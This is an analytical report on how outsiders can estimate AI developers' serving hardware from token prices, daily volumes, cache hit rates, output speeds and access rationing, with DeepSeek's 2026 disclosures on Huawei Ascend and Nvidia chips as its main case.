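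Without this difference, the payback rule would be a simple way to estimate the size of a serving fleet. If DeepSeek sells $300 million of tokens in a year, a ten-month payback implies $250 million of hardware, or about 8,300 chips at $30,000 each. Revenue of $38 per chip-hour implies only about 900 chips, roughly a ninth as many. Both estimates rely on statements attributed to DeepSeek or its founder.

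Liang's other remarks don't suggest that he planned to sell at a loss. In the extracts translated by The Lowdown (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, he calls for "a reasonable profit" and says DeepSeek may already be close to a net profit. But he was speaking to people who had just invested in the company, so he had reason to make its prices sound sustainable.

### Can state support explain low Chinese prices?

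China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reports that mainstream Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much per token as comparable foreign ones. It attributes the difference mainly to cheaper energy and computing infrastructure in China.

Electricity is too small a part of the cost to explain much of the price difference. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100's 1.4 kilowatts cost 14 cents an hour, about 12% of SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.17 an hour for owning and running the chip. Halving the electricity price would therefore lower the total by 6%. Electricity discounts matter more for chips that use more power for the same work, but they could not produce a sixfold difference in price.

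Some Chinese local governments issue compute vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips, and these can have a larger effect. If a voucher covers 30% of the rent and the developer passes on the whole saving, an analyst who uses the full rent will underestimate the amount of hardware by 30%. Cloud credits from an investor have the same effect. For such support alone to explain a sixfold price difference, it would have to cover 83% of the cost.

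Vouchers can also go to a developer's customers. These vouchers increase demand without lowering the listed price, so an analyst who looks only at prices will miss them.

Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek "a single cent". ChinaTalk reads this as reassurance that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully, and advises against taking it literally. The remark isn't evidence about vouchers or cheap power at the data centers DeepSeek uses. The markups discussed above vary by much larger factors than these subsidies plausibly could, so an analyst should worry about markups first.

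### From price war to shortage, and back

DeepSeek changed its prices in an unsettled market. Chinese developers had fought a price war in 2024 and 2025, which seemed to end in early 2026 as demand outgrew the supply of chips. CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026) lists the increases:

| Company | Date in 2026 | Increase | What became more expensive |
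|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | February | Up to 100% | Access to its models |
| Baidu Cloud | March | Not given | AI computing and storage |
| Alibaba Cloud | April 18 | 5–34% | AI computing |
| Tencent Cloud | May 9 | 5% | AI computing and related cloud services |

Z.ai raised its prices again when it released the weights of GLM-5.1. Its increases affect an estimate differently from those of the cloud companies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent charged more for computing itself, which raised costs for developers that rent from them. An analyst who used Alibaba's old rental price would overestimate the hardware by at most 34%. Z.ai charged more for tokens after a new model attracted more users than its chips could serve. Treating a doubled price as a doubled cost would double the estimate of hardware per token, even though the price rose because chips were scarce.

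Rental prices and token prices soon moved in opposite directions. Tencent raised its computing fees on May 9, and DeepSeek's permanent discount two weeks later pushed Tencent to cut its model prices. Falling token prices that spring therefore didn't show that chips had become cheaper or more plentiful in China.

American prices changed direction a little later. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and tightened usage limits by April, according to Gordon. On July 31, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model, Fable 5. Anthropic's lower price was for a different model, so unlike OpenAI's cut, it doesn't show a change in markup.

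OpenAI could afford to cut its prices because the cost of producing a token had been falling faster than prices had. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* found that savings from newer chips had raised large developers' margins. A competitor's discount can then force a developer to give up profit it had been making for months.

A large cut in the price of an existing model can therefore put a lower bound on its old markup. If Luna still covers its costs at $1.20, and those costs didn't change on the day of the cut, then the old price was at least five times cost. An analyst who had assumed a markup of 100% would have overestimated the hardware used per token by a factor of at least 2.5. By the same reasoning, V4-Pro's launch price was at least four times cost, but only if DeepSeek wasn't losing money at 6 yuan.

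## How many chips do token volume and output speed imply?

A price can at best show how much hardware one token needs. If a developer also reveals how many tokens it processes, an outsider can estimate the whole service's hardware without guessing a markup. DeepSeek is the best available test of this method because it published a daily volume in October 2026 and the speed of its cards in December. The main source of error is cached input, which can throw the estimate off by a factor of more than thirty.

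### From tokens to chips

The calculation is

chips = tokens per day ÷ (throughput per chip × 86,400 × share of time busy)

where throughput is in tokens per second and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An outsider should do it separately for prefill and decode, because a chip reads input several times faster than it writes output. Large developers also run the two stages on different machines. DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-card servers for prefill and groups of 64 to 128 linked cards for decode, and it changes the balance between them as traffic changes, according to 卜.

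In October, DeepSeek said that one cluster serving V4.1 Flash processed 155 trillion tokens a day, along with the figure of $38 in revenue per card-hour. In December, it published measurements of the same model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a prefill card at full load processed 26,030 new input tokens per second, or 929,600 with cache hits included, and 97.2% of input tokens were cache hits. The larger number follows from the smaller one:

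26,030 ÷ (1 − 0.972) ≈ 929,600

If the 155 trillion tokens include cached input, reading them would take

155 × 10¹² ÷ (929,600 × 86,400) ≈ 1,900 cards

at full load. An outsider who used the rate for new tokens would get about 69,000 cards, or 36 times as many. Both numbers leave out the cards that write the answers.

The rate of 26,030 tokens per second is believable for this chip. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read input, so each token takes about 16 billion FLOP and the card performs about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a detailed reading of DeepSeek's charts, gives the 950DT's peak as 8.04 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The card would be running at 52% of that peak, which is high but possible when it processes thousands of tokens together.

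### The caching error

The number of prefill cards is proportional to the share of input that is new. At rates like DeepSeek's, a small change in the hit rate therefore has a large effect:

| Share of input that is cached | Ascend prefill cards for 155 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69,000 |
| 50% | 34,000 |
| 90% | 6,900 |
| 95% | 3,400 |
| 97.2% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 690 |

Raising the cache hit rate from 97.2% to 98.2% would cut the number of prefill cards by more than a third. An outsider also can't rely on old hit rates. In DeepSeek's accounts for February 2025, 56% of input tokens were cache hits, and assuming the same share for 2026 would give an estimate of 30,000 prefill cards.

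DeepSeek's storage figures make it very likely that the 155 trillion tokens include cached ones, though the company did not say so outright. 卜 also reports that DeepSeek keeps its records of past conversations in a store of about 100 pebibytes (113 million gigabytes), holding those from agents for three days and those from the chatbot for seven. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* gives the size of these records as about 890 bytes per token. If all 155 trillion tokens were new, they would add 138 million gigabytes a day and fill the store in about 20 hours. With a 97.2% cache hit rate, a week of new records would take up about a quarter of the store.

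Reply times can also lead to an overestimate of the number of chips if caching is ignored. In DeepSeek's December measurements, requests averaged 98,440 input tokens, and half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds. Processing the whole prompt in that time would take about 14 Ascend cards per request. With caching, only about 2,800 of the tokens are new, and one card's share of throughput can process those in a tenth of a second. A tester can measure the effect of caching by sending a long prompt of random text, which can't be in the cache, then sending it again and comparing the reply times.

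Token totals are an even worse basis for comparing companies. 快科技 compared DeepSeek's 155 trillion with an estimate of about 100 trillion a day for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That estimate came from asking an AI system, so it deserves little weight. Even if it were right, DeepSeek wouldn't necessarily have more chips than the other two companies combined, because their models are probably much larger and outsiders don't know their hit rates.

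### Adding decode and checking against revenue

The number of decode cards depends on how many of the 155 trillion tokens are output, which DeepSeek has not published. An investor who posts as Zephyr assumed 1%, according to 龙 in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. For a request with 98,000 input tokens, that means an answer of about 1,000 tokens, which is reasonable for an agent that mostly reads files and issues short commands.

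On that assumption, the cluster generates 1.55 trillion tokens a day, or about 18 million per second. Based on DeepSeek's charts, an Ascend card appears to produce about 8,400 output tokens per second at the speed DeepSeek's users receive. Decode would therefore take about 2,100 Ascend cards, slightly more than prefill, even though output is 1% of the tokens.

The October revenue figure allows a check. The table uses DeepSeek's off-peak prices and the December hit rate:

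| Type of token | Trillions a day | Price per million | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 149.2 | $0.003 | $447,000 |
| Input, new | 4.3 | $0.15 | $645,000 |
| Output | 1.55 | $0.60 | $930,000 |

The total is about $2.02 million a day. A card that earns $38 an hour earns $912 a day, so the cluster would have about 2,200 cards. That is well below the about 4,000 Ascend cards that prefill and decode would need together, and the gap grows if the cards aren't always busy.

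The likely reason is that the October cluster ran mostly on Nvidia chips. Zephyr used speeds of 80,000 new input tokens and 16,000 output tokens per second for those. Repeating the calculation for both kinds of card, at the 80% load that DeepSeek assumed in December, gives:

| Card | Prefill, full load | Decode, full load | Total at 80% load | Total from revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 1,900 | 2,100 | 5,100 | 4,800 |
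| Nvidia, Zephyr's speeds | 600 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The revenue column uses $38 per card-hour for Nvidia and DeepSeek's December figure of 117.9 yuan for Ascend. The two methods agree to within about 6%, but they use much of the same information, since 腾讯科技 describes the $38 as theoretical revenue calculated from token volume and list prices. Their agreement also can't rule out an error in the output share, because a higher share raises both estimates. With 0.5% output, both methods give 3,700 Ascend cards, and with 2%, the volume method gives 7,700 and the revenue method 6,900.

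It is uncertain which chips produced the October figure. At the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's price lists, $38 is about 253 yuan, which is between the 117.9 yuan DeepSeek reported for an Ascend card in December and the 318.1 yuan for a competing chip. A cluster of two-thirds Nvidia cards and one-third Ascend cards would earn about that much per card. A cluster of Nvidia cards would too, if it ran October's software or served a different mix of traffic. A cluster of only Ascend cards is unlikely, because each card would have had to earn more than twice its December figure.

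The 80% load is also an assumption. 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, notes that DeepSeek used this figure to calculate revenue without measuring it, and that the December measurements lasted two hours on one afternoon. If cards were busy 50% of the time over a whole day, 155 trillion tokens would take about 8,100 Ascend cards.

The same article divides the 117.9 yuan into 41% from cached input and 59% from new input, which leaves nothing for output. By that division, a prefill card at 80% load would earn 127 yuan an hour, more than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's lower average makes sense if it also covers decode cards, which earn about 97 yuan an hour at 8,400 tokens per second and 80% load. An outsider who followed the article's division would leave out roughly half of the Ascend cards.

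Outsiders can check some of this because DeepSeek has published the serving code. 钛媒体 reports that the public version is at most 5% slower than the one DeepSeek uses. But the release lacks the system that stores and reuses old conversations (刘, 2026, *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*). A company with the right cards can therefore measure how fast those cards process new tokens, but it can't reproduce DeepSeek's hit rate, which depends on DeepSeek's customers as well as its software.

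### Why an August estimate was so much lower

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated in August that DeepSeek processed 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day for API and business customers. They based this on its estimated revenue and published prices, and excluded its free chatbot. DeepSeek's October figure, for a single cluster, is 16 to 52 times their estimate.

Growth explains part of the difference. In August, the marketplace OpenRouter sent about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. 大G看科技 reports that OpenRouter's total for DeepSeek's models was 100 trillion a week by early December, or about 14 trillion a day, a 13-fold increase in four months. If all of DeepSeek's traffic grew at the same steady rate, the August range would have become 16 to 54 trillion by the time of the October disclosure, leaving a factor of 3 to 10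 unexplained. OpenRouter is an imperfect guide because its users switch models easily and other companies also host DeepSeek's models there.

Caching could account for the rest. To turn revenue into tokens, an analyst divides by an average price, and a cached token costs a fiftieth as much as a new one. Suppose DeepSeek sells $300 million of tokens a year, or about $820,000 a day, at V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices and with 1% output:

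| Assumed hit rate | Average price per million tokens | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.082 | 10 trillion |
| 80% | $0.038 | 22 trillion |
| 97.2% | $0.013 | 63 trillion |

The same revenue is consistent with 10 trillion or 63 trillion tokens, depending on the hit rate. The total also depends on which tokens are counted. If the assumptions above are right, only about 5.8 trillion of October's 155 trillion tokens were new input or output, which is within the August range.

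Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimated capacity directly from the hardware. They calculated that the 16,000 Huawei chips in the leaked transcript could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of them ran V4-Flash, or roughly 0.7 to 1.1 billion per chip. DeepSeek's later figures for V4.1 Flash imply about 30 billion tokens a day per Ascend card including cache hits, but only 1.2 billion tokens of new input and output. The estimate was therefore close for tokens that need fresh computation but far too low for the totals DeepSeek publishes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because V4.1 Flash uses fewer active parameters to read input than V4-Flash did.

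Free users may add a good deal to the October total, and the 155 trillion could also be the cluster's capacity rather than its typical daily traffic. At list prices, that volume would bring in about $740 million a year, somewhat more than the few hundred million dollars Liang reportedly expected from business customers in 2026. Rapid growth, many free users or a cluster that is often less busy could explain the difference. DeepSeek has not published what share of its traffic is paid.

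### What limits output speed

Output speed is easier to observe than volume, since anyone with an account can time a model's answers. It depends on how long each step of decode takes. A simplified formula is

time per step = fixed delay + (weights read + users × record per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a chip can fetch per second. If each step produces one token for every user, then

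speed per user = 1 ÷ time per step

throughput = users ÷ time per step

If a chip fetches 4,000 gigabytes per second and a model needs 16 gigabytes of weights at every step, fetching the weights takes 4 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 250 tokens per second. If the chip instead serves 64 users, each with a 98,000-token conversation stored at 890 bytes per token, it must also fetch 5.6 gigabytes of conversation data at each step, which then takes 5.4 milliseconds. Each user gets 185 tokens per second, about a quarter fewer than before, but the chip produces almost 12,000 tokens per second in total. Each token therefore takes about 98% less chip time.

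Larger batches eventually run into other limits. Once enough users share each fetched weight, the chip's arithmetic takes longer than the memory transfers. In a mixture of experts, more users also activate more experts, so the chip has more weights to fetch. To reduce the weights each chip must read, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 64 to 128 chips during decode, while prefill needs only 2 to 8, as 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* explains.

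A developer can also increase speed by dividing the model among more chips. Eight of the chips in the example would fetch the weights in half a millisecond. But the chips have to exchange results in every layer. With 40 layers and two exchanges of 10 microseconds in each, communication takes 0.8 milliseconds, and one user gets about 770 tokens per second. Using 64 chips, eight times as many, raises the speed only to about 1,160 tokens per second, which is 1.5 times as fast.

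For each output speed, there is a cheapest combination of batch size and number of chips. Plotting the lowest cost at each speed gives a curve that rises gently at first and then steeply as speed increases. The developer chooses a point on this curve. An outsider who measures speed learns roughly where that point is, but not how many copies of that combination the developer runs.

Speculative decoding shifts the whole curve. A small, fast component drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one step, keeping those that match what it would have produced. In DeepSeek's tests, the component drafted three tokens at a time and the main model accepted 75% of them. If each token has a 75% chance of acceptance and the first rejection discards the rest, a step produces 2.7 tokens on average. With few users, checking the drafts adds almost no time, because the chip's arithmetic units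 would otherwise sit idle while data loads from memory. With many users, checking tokens that are then rejected uses capacity that could serve others. DeepSeek therefore varies how many drafted tokens it checks, which raised its throughput by 6% compared with always checking five.

### What 138 and 848 tokens per second reveal

钛媒体 read the values below from DeepSeek's charts for V4.1 Flash, which compare the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200 under the same settings. The speeds are throughput divided by the number of users:

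| Users per card | Ascend: tokens per second per card | Ascend: speed per user | B200: tokens per second per card | B200: speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 340 | 2,900 | 360 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 290 | 5,600 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 210 | 10,500 | 330 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 130 | 17,900 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 71 | 23,800 | 190 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 39 | 27,600 | 110 |

The same Ascend card can give its users anywhere from 39 to 340 tokens per second. Serving the same traffic at the highest speed takes 3.7 times as many cards as at the lowest. An outsider can infer a large fleet from fast answers only if the traffic is known, and in that case the volume calculation is more direct.

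DeepSeek's users each got about 138 tokens per second from its Ascend cards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 钛媒体 infers from the chart that each decode card was serving about 64 people at once, which is the basis for the 8,400 tokens per second used above. The estimate of 64 is approximate because the charts are for conversations of about 130,000 tokens, while real requests averaged 98,000. If each card had served only 32 people, decode would have taken about 2,600 cards rather than 2,100.

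This inference works because DeepSeek named the chip. B200s would also deliver 138 tokens per second to each user, with between 128 and 256 users per card, but each card would produce about 25,000 tokens per second in total, three times as many as an Ascend card. A customer who timed the answers would see no difference, so an outsider who didn't know the chip would have to allow for a threefold error in the number of decode cards, even with DeepSeek's own charts.

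A high speed in a single-user test is weak evidence of how many chips a developer has. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached that speed for a single agent on a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 linked chips. That is six times the speed DeepSeek's users get. But if the agent had the whole rack to itself, each chip produced only about 12 tokens per second, compared with 8,400 for an Ascend card in production. Any company that can rent one rack can match the result. The same rack produced 596 tokens per second about a month earlier, so the speed rose by 42% with no additional chips.

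Throughput per chip can change just as quickly. Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing* describes an attempt to maximize V4-Flash's output on a four-chip machine. Changing how the chips divided the attention work raised output from 5,856 to 12,802 tokens per second. An outsider who used the lower figure to convert token volume into chips would overestimate the number of chips in a better-configured fleet by a factor of 2.2.

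Output speed can still rule out some hardware and software setups. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that the Ascend system runs at 332 tokens per second with few users. If DeepSeek began to serve V4.1 Flash at 800 tokens per second, its customers could conclude that it was using other hardware, much better software or a far more expensive arrangement of the same cards, but they couldn't tell whether it had bought any chips.

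### How many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

Chinese developers increasingly serve their models on Huawei chips, so an estimate in Ascend cards needs converting before anyone can compare it with an American fleet. The right ratio depends on the work:

| Basis of comparison | Nvidia chip | Ascend 950DTs per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decode with 8 users per card | B200 | 1.1 |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | GB300 | 2 |
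| Decode with 64 users per card | B200 | 2.1 |
| Revenue per card-hour | Probably B200 or GB200 | 2.7 |
| Decode with 256 users per card | B200 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, in production | Probably B200 or GB200 | 3 |
| Serving, modeled | GB300 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers | B200 | 5.6 |
| Training, modeled | GB300 | 8–10 |

The modeled figures and the memory ratio come from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. They consider Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip reasonable for serving but not for training. Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic matters most in training, which also requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly. The training ratio depends on their assumptions about utilization and failures, whereas DeepSeek measured most of the serving ratios on a real model.

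DeepSeek reports revenue of 117.9 yuan per card-hour for the Ascend and 318.1 yuan for a chip it did not name. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concludes that the unnamed chip is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code supports that generation. DeepSeek calculated both figures at off-peak prices, as 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes. Peak prices would double them. If DeepSeek used the same prices and traffic for both chips, the unnamed chip does about 2.7 times as much useful work per card as the Ascend.

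An Ascend card earns 37% as much as its competitor, so it is the cheaper way to serve V4.1 Flash if buying and running it costs less than 37% as much. DeepSeek has not published either cost. Its use of Huawei chips doesn't show that they are cheaper, since export controls may leave it no choice.

Using the wrong row of the table can badly distort a comparison. Ten thousand 950DTs can do the serving work of about 3,700 B200s, but the training work of only 1,000 to 1,250 GB300s. Converting them by peak arithmetic would give about 1,800 B200s, roughly half the serving figure.

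Li built the Epoch AI index described earlier, the Inference Performance Index, to avoid this kind of error. The choice of measure could also change comparisons between whole sites. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of its recent work, reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. If that figure reflects peak arithmetic, and if the chips at the two sites compare as the 950DT and B200 do, Horinger's serving capacity would be about 15% of Colossus 2's.

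*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei sells or tests many variants of the Ascend 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the chips it makes meet the full specification. Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so these variants are likely to be slower at both prefill and decode. A report that a developer has received 10,000 Ascend 950s therefore leaves their combined speed uncertain, and DeepSeek's measurements apply only to the variant it used.

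Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it takes about three 950DTs to match a GB300's output, but that the two chips use about the same energy per generated token. An outsider who knows only how much power a data center uses for serving can therefore expect similar output from either chip. Huawei's older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token, so a data center using it would produce about a third as many tokens with the same power.

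## What do rate limits, outages and rationed access show?

When more people want a model than its developer can serve, the developer has to turn some of them away, slow them down or charge them more. Customers notice this even if the developer publishes no token volumes. A shortage means demand exceeds the capacity the developer has assigned to serving, which can happen whether it has two thousand chips or a million.

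### How developers ration

Most developers cap what each account can use. MiniMax's *Rate Limits* lists caps for the M2.7 model of 500 requests and 20 million tokens per minute, counting input and output tokens together. A customer who used the full token allowance all day would process 28.8 billion tokens, and a thousand such customers would process 28.8 trillion. MiniMax doesn't need that much capacity unless they all reach their caps at once, so an outsider can't estimate capacity by multiplying the cap by the number of customers.

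Developers also set caps for other reasons, such as preventing abuse and sharing access fairly. MiniMax caps its newer M3 at 200 requests and 10 million tokens, which is lower than its caps for M2.7. M3 may need more computation per token, more people may want it, or MiniMax may have given it fewer chips. Subscriptions often have caps over longer periods. MiniMax limits subscribers' use over five hours and over a week, and may tighten the per-minute limits at busy times.

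If caps aren't enough, a developer can refuse new business. DeepSeek stopped selling API credit in early February 2025 and resumed after nearly three weeks, according to The Japan Times (2025). Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* reported that customers could still spend the credit they had. In 2024, the Chinese livestreaming platform Kuaishou limited how many people could test its video model Kling, according to Fortune (2024).

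A developer can also favor certain customers. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that some business clients committed to spending tens of millions of dollars with Moonshot to get priority. Anthropic restricted one new model to about forty organizations, which the investor Tunguz attributes to both limited capacity and security. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered. A developer can instead ration by price, as DeepSeek does with its peak surcharges.

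Without any of these measures, requests pile up in a queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is

wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. At 80% load, the wait is 4 times the time it takes to handle a request, and at 95% it is 19 times. Real services have many servers and shorter waits, but their waits also rise steeply near full load. Service can therefore become much worse after demand grows by less than a fifth, so very long delays don't imply a very large shortage.

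### The Chinese shortage of spring 2026

Several Chinese developers ran short of computing power at about the same time. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described the shortage in April, though many of its company details come from an attached AI-generated digest. The table combines those details with two CnTechPost reports, *MiniMax to limit peak traffic as M2.7 model demand surges* (2026) and *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

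| Company | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | January | Cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level |
| Moonshot | After K2.5's release in January | Tightened limits on tokens per minute |
| Z.ai | February 16 | Appealed for chips and computing partners after GLM-5's release led to queues and delays |
| MiniMax | March 20 | Announced limits on agents on weekday afternoons, and weekly quotas for new customers |
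| DeepSeek | Late March | Had an outage of nearly 12 hours |
| Alibaba Cloud | April | Stopped selling its basic coding package |
| Z.ai | April 13 | Refunded coding subscribers |

MiniMax's limits applied from about 3 to 5:30 p.m. Subscribers on its two cheapest plans could run about one agent at a time, and those on the most expensive plan about four. The weekly quotas applied only to customers who bought a plan after March 23.

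Agents drove much of the demand. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw use tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Weekly token use on OpenRouter was seven to eight times higher in April than a year earlier. The need for chips grew less than token use because most of an agent's input is cached. If a task uses 100 times as much input as before but 95% of it is now cached, the new input to process rises only fivefold. Longer outputs still need extra decode capacity.

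The companies also had more chips than before, so tighter limits do not necessarily mean a shrinking fleet. Z.ai had expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times by mid-February and still could not keep up with demand. According to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real*, Zhang said that Z.ai's API prices rose 83% in the first quarter while usage grew 400%.

Poor planning made Z.ai's problems worse. On February 21, the company appealed to chip providers again and admitted that it had released GLM-5 to subscribers too slowly, explained its usage rules badly and designed a poor upgrade process, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. An outsider could have mistaken some of the resulting complaints for signs of a chip shortage.

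Z.ai has since opened its coding subscription to everyone, in August, while MiniMax has kept its five-hour and weekly quotas. Moonshot ran short of capacity again on July 19, three days after releasing Kimi K3, and paused new subscriptions. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that demand had nearly reached Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours and that many users found K3 slower than the leading American models. Moonshot promised to add capacity and reopen subscriptions in batches.

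In October, Moonshot apologized for limiting access after it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) reported that the company restored a quarter of subscribers' monthly quota, about a week's use. It also adjusted the model to write shorter answers and delegate less work to other agents. Part of the problem was therefore the number of tokens the model used per task, which Moonshot could reduce without adding chips.

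### American developers rationed too

In the same months, Anthropic lowered its coding subscribers' limits at peak hours, and on April 4 it stopped letting them use their subscriptions with outside agents such as OpenClaw. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described the company's limits as aggressive and linked them to its struggle to meet developers' needs.

Anthropic eased the limits on May 6, when it announced a lease of SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data center. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the new capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the same as Epoch AI's figure for an H100. The leased chips alone were probably equivalent to at least 200,000 H100s.

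Anthropic and MiniMax both rationed users that spring, although Anthropic's new lease alone had about 20 times as many chips as MiniMax's estimated serving fleet. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a cost of sales of $95.8 million. If all of that had gone to renting chips at $2 per chip per hour, it would have paid for about 11,000 chips for the half year.

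OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, was also short of compute. Tunguz quotes its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the capacity to pursue. In *Regional Priority Routing Failure* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer in India complained of constant "Servers are busy" errors on April 1. One complaint is weak evidence of a general shortage, but it shows that even Google, which owns far more chips, can turn customers away.

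How much a developer rations access doesn't show whether it has more computing power than other developers, because those with more chips often have more customers and larger models, and may also keep more chips for research.

### Serving by day, training by night

A developer decides how many of its chips serve users, and can change that number within a day. On the day in February 2025 that DeepSeek's accounts cover, it used all its nodes to serve users at the daytime peak, according to The Decoder, and moved some to research and training at night. If the peak of 278 nodes was the whole pool, about 51 nodes, or 410 chips, were available for other work on average.

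Those 410 chips would have needed about nine months to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. To train another large model at that time, DeepSeek would have needed other chips, not used to serve customers. Customers would have seen the same daytime shortage whether DeepSeek had those other chips or had none and had given up most of its training capacity to serve them.

MiniMax's accounts suggest that it used a lot of computing power for training while it rationed customers' access. It spent $296.9 million on R&D in the first half of 2026 and attributes the increase in that spending mainly to cloud services for training. Even without the pay of all its employees ($68.9 million), R&D spending was 2.4 times the cost of sales. Not all of that went to compute, and the figures cover six months, not just the weeks of the shortage. But MiniMax could probably have served many more users by training less.

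Alibaba also gave priority to training. Its Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments over the Spring Festival holiday to free computing power for its models, according to Caixin. Conversely, a developer can seem well supplied because it has just finished a training run and moved its training chips to serving.

Moving chips at night also makes performance harder to interpret. If the developer withdraws chips as demand falls at night, response speed can stay the same all day even when daytime capacity is tight. An outsider could then mistake the lack of faster answers at night for a sign of ample daytime capacity.

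### Following one model over time

Rationing is more informative when an outsider follows one model at one developer for months. The outsider can send the same kinds of requests every hour, with new random text to avoid cache hits, and record the delay before each answer, the output speed and the share of requests that fail. Error codes can help separate the causes of failure. Code 429 commonly means that an account has exceeded its cap, and 503 that the server is overloaded or down. Failures at the same busy hours every weekday suggest a shortage of computing power. A single long outage, like DeepSeek's in March, could equally come from a software fault.

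The next step is to correct for demand. OpenRouter's token counts give a rough idea of demand, though they cover only one group of customers. Releasing a model's weights can also reduce demand for the developer's own service. Moonshot was serving K3 itself when it paused subscriptions in July, but other companies could host the model once the weights came out. If restrictions eased after that, it could have been because customers had gone elsewhere.

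This example uses invented numbers. A company closes sign-ups in March and reopens them in June. Speed, error rates and the mix of cached, new and output tokens are the same in both months.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sign-ups closed | Open to all |
| Tokens served per day | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Throughput per chip (March = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chips serving users (March = 1) | 1 | At least 2 |

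The company was turning customers away in March, so its volume was close to its capacity. In June it may have had capacity to spare, so its volume of 30 trillion is a minimum for its capacity that month, which means capacity rose at least threefold. Over the same months, independent hosts of the same model got 50% more throughput from unchanged chips. If the company's software improved equally, the number of chips serving users at least doubled.

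The fleet may still not have grown. If the company finished a training run in May and raised the share of its chips that serve users from 40% to 80%, that shift alone would explain the whole change. If the share stayed the same, the fleet at least doubled. If the company had served only 8 trillion tokens a day in June, lower demand alone could explain the open sign-ups.

Anthropic's change in May is the clearest real case, because the company named the chips behind it. An outsider who saw the higher limits could have guessed correctly that Anthropic had gained capacity, but not how much. Anthropic doubled its five-hour limits, but only subscribers who had been reaching the old limits would use more. The new limits took effect immediately, but the chips were due to become available within the month, so the date when limits rise may not be when the chips arrive.

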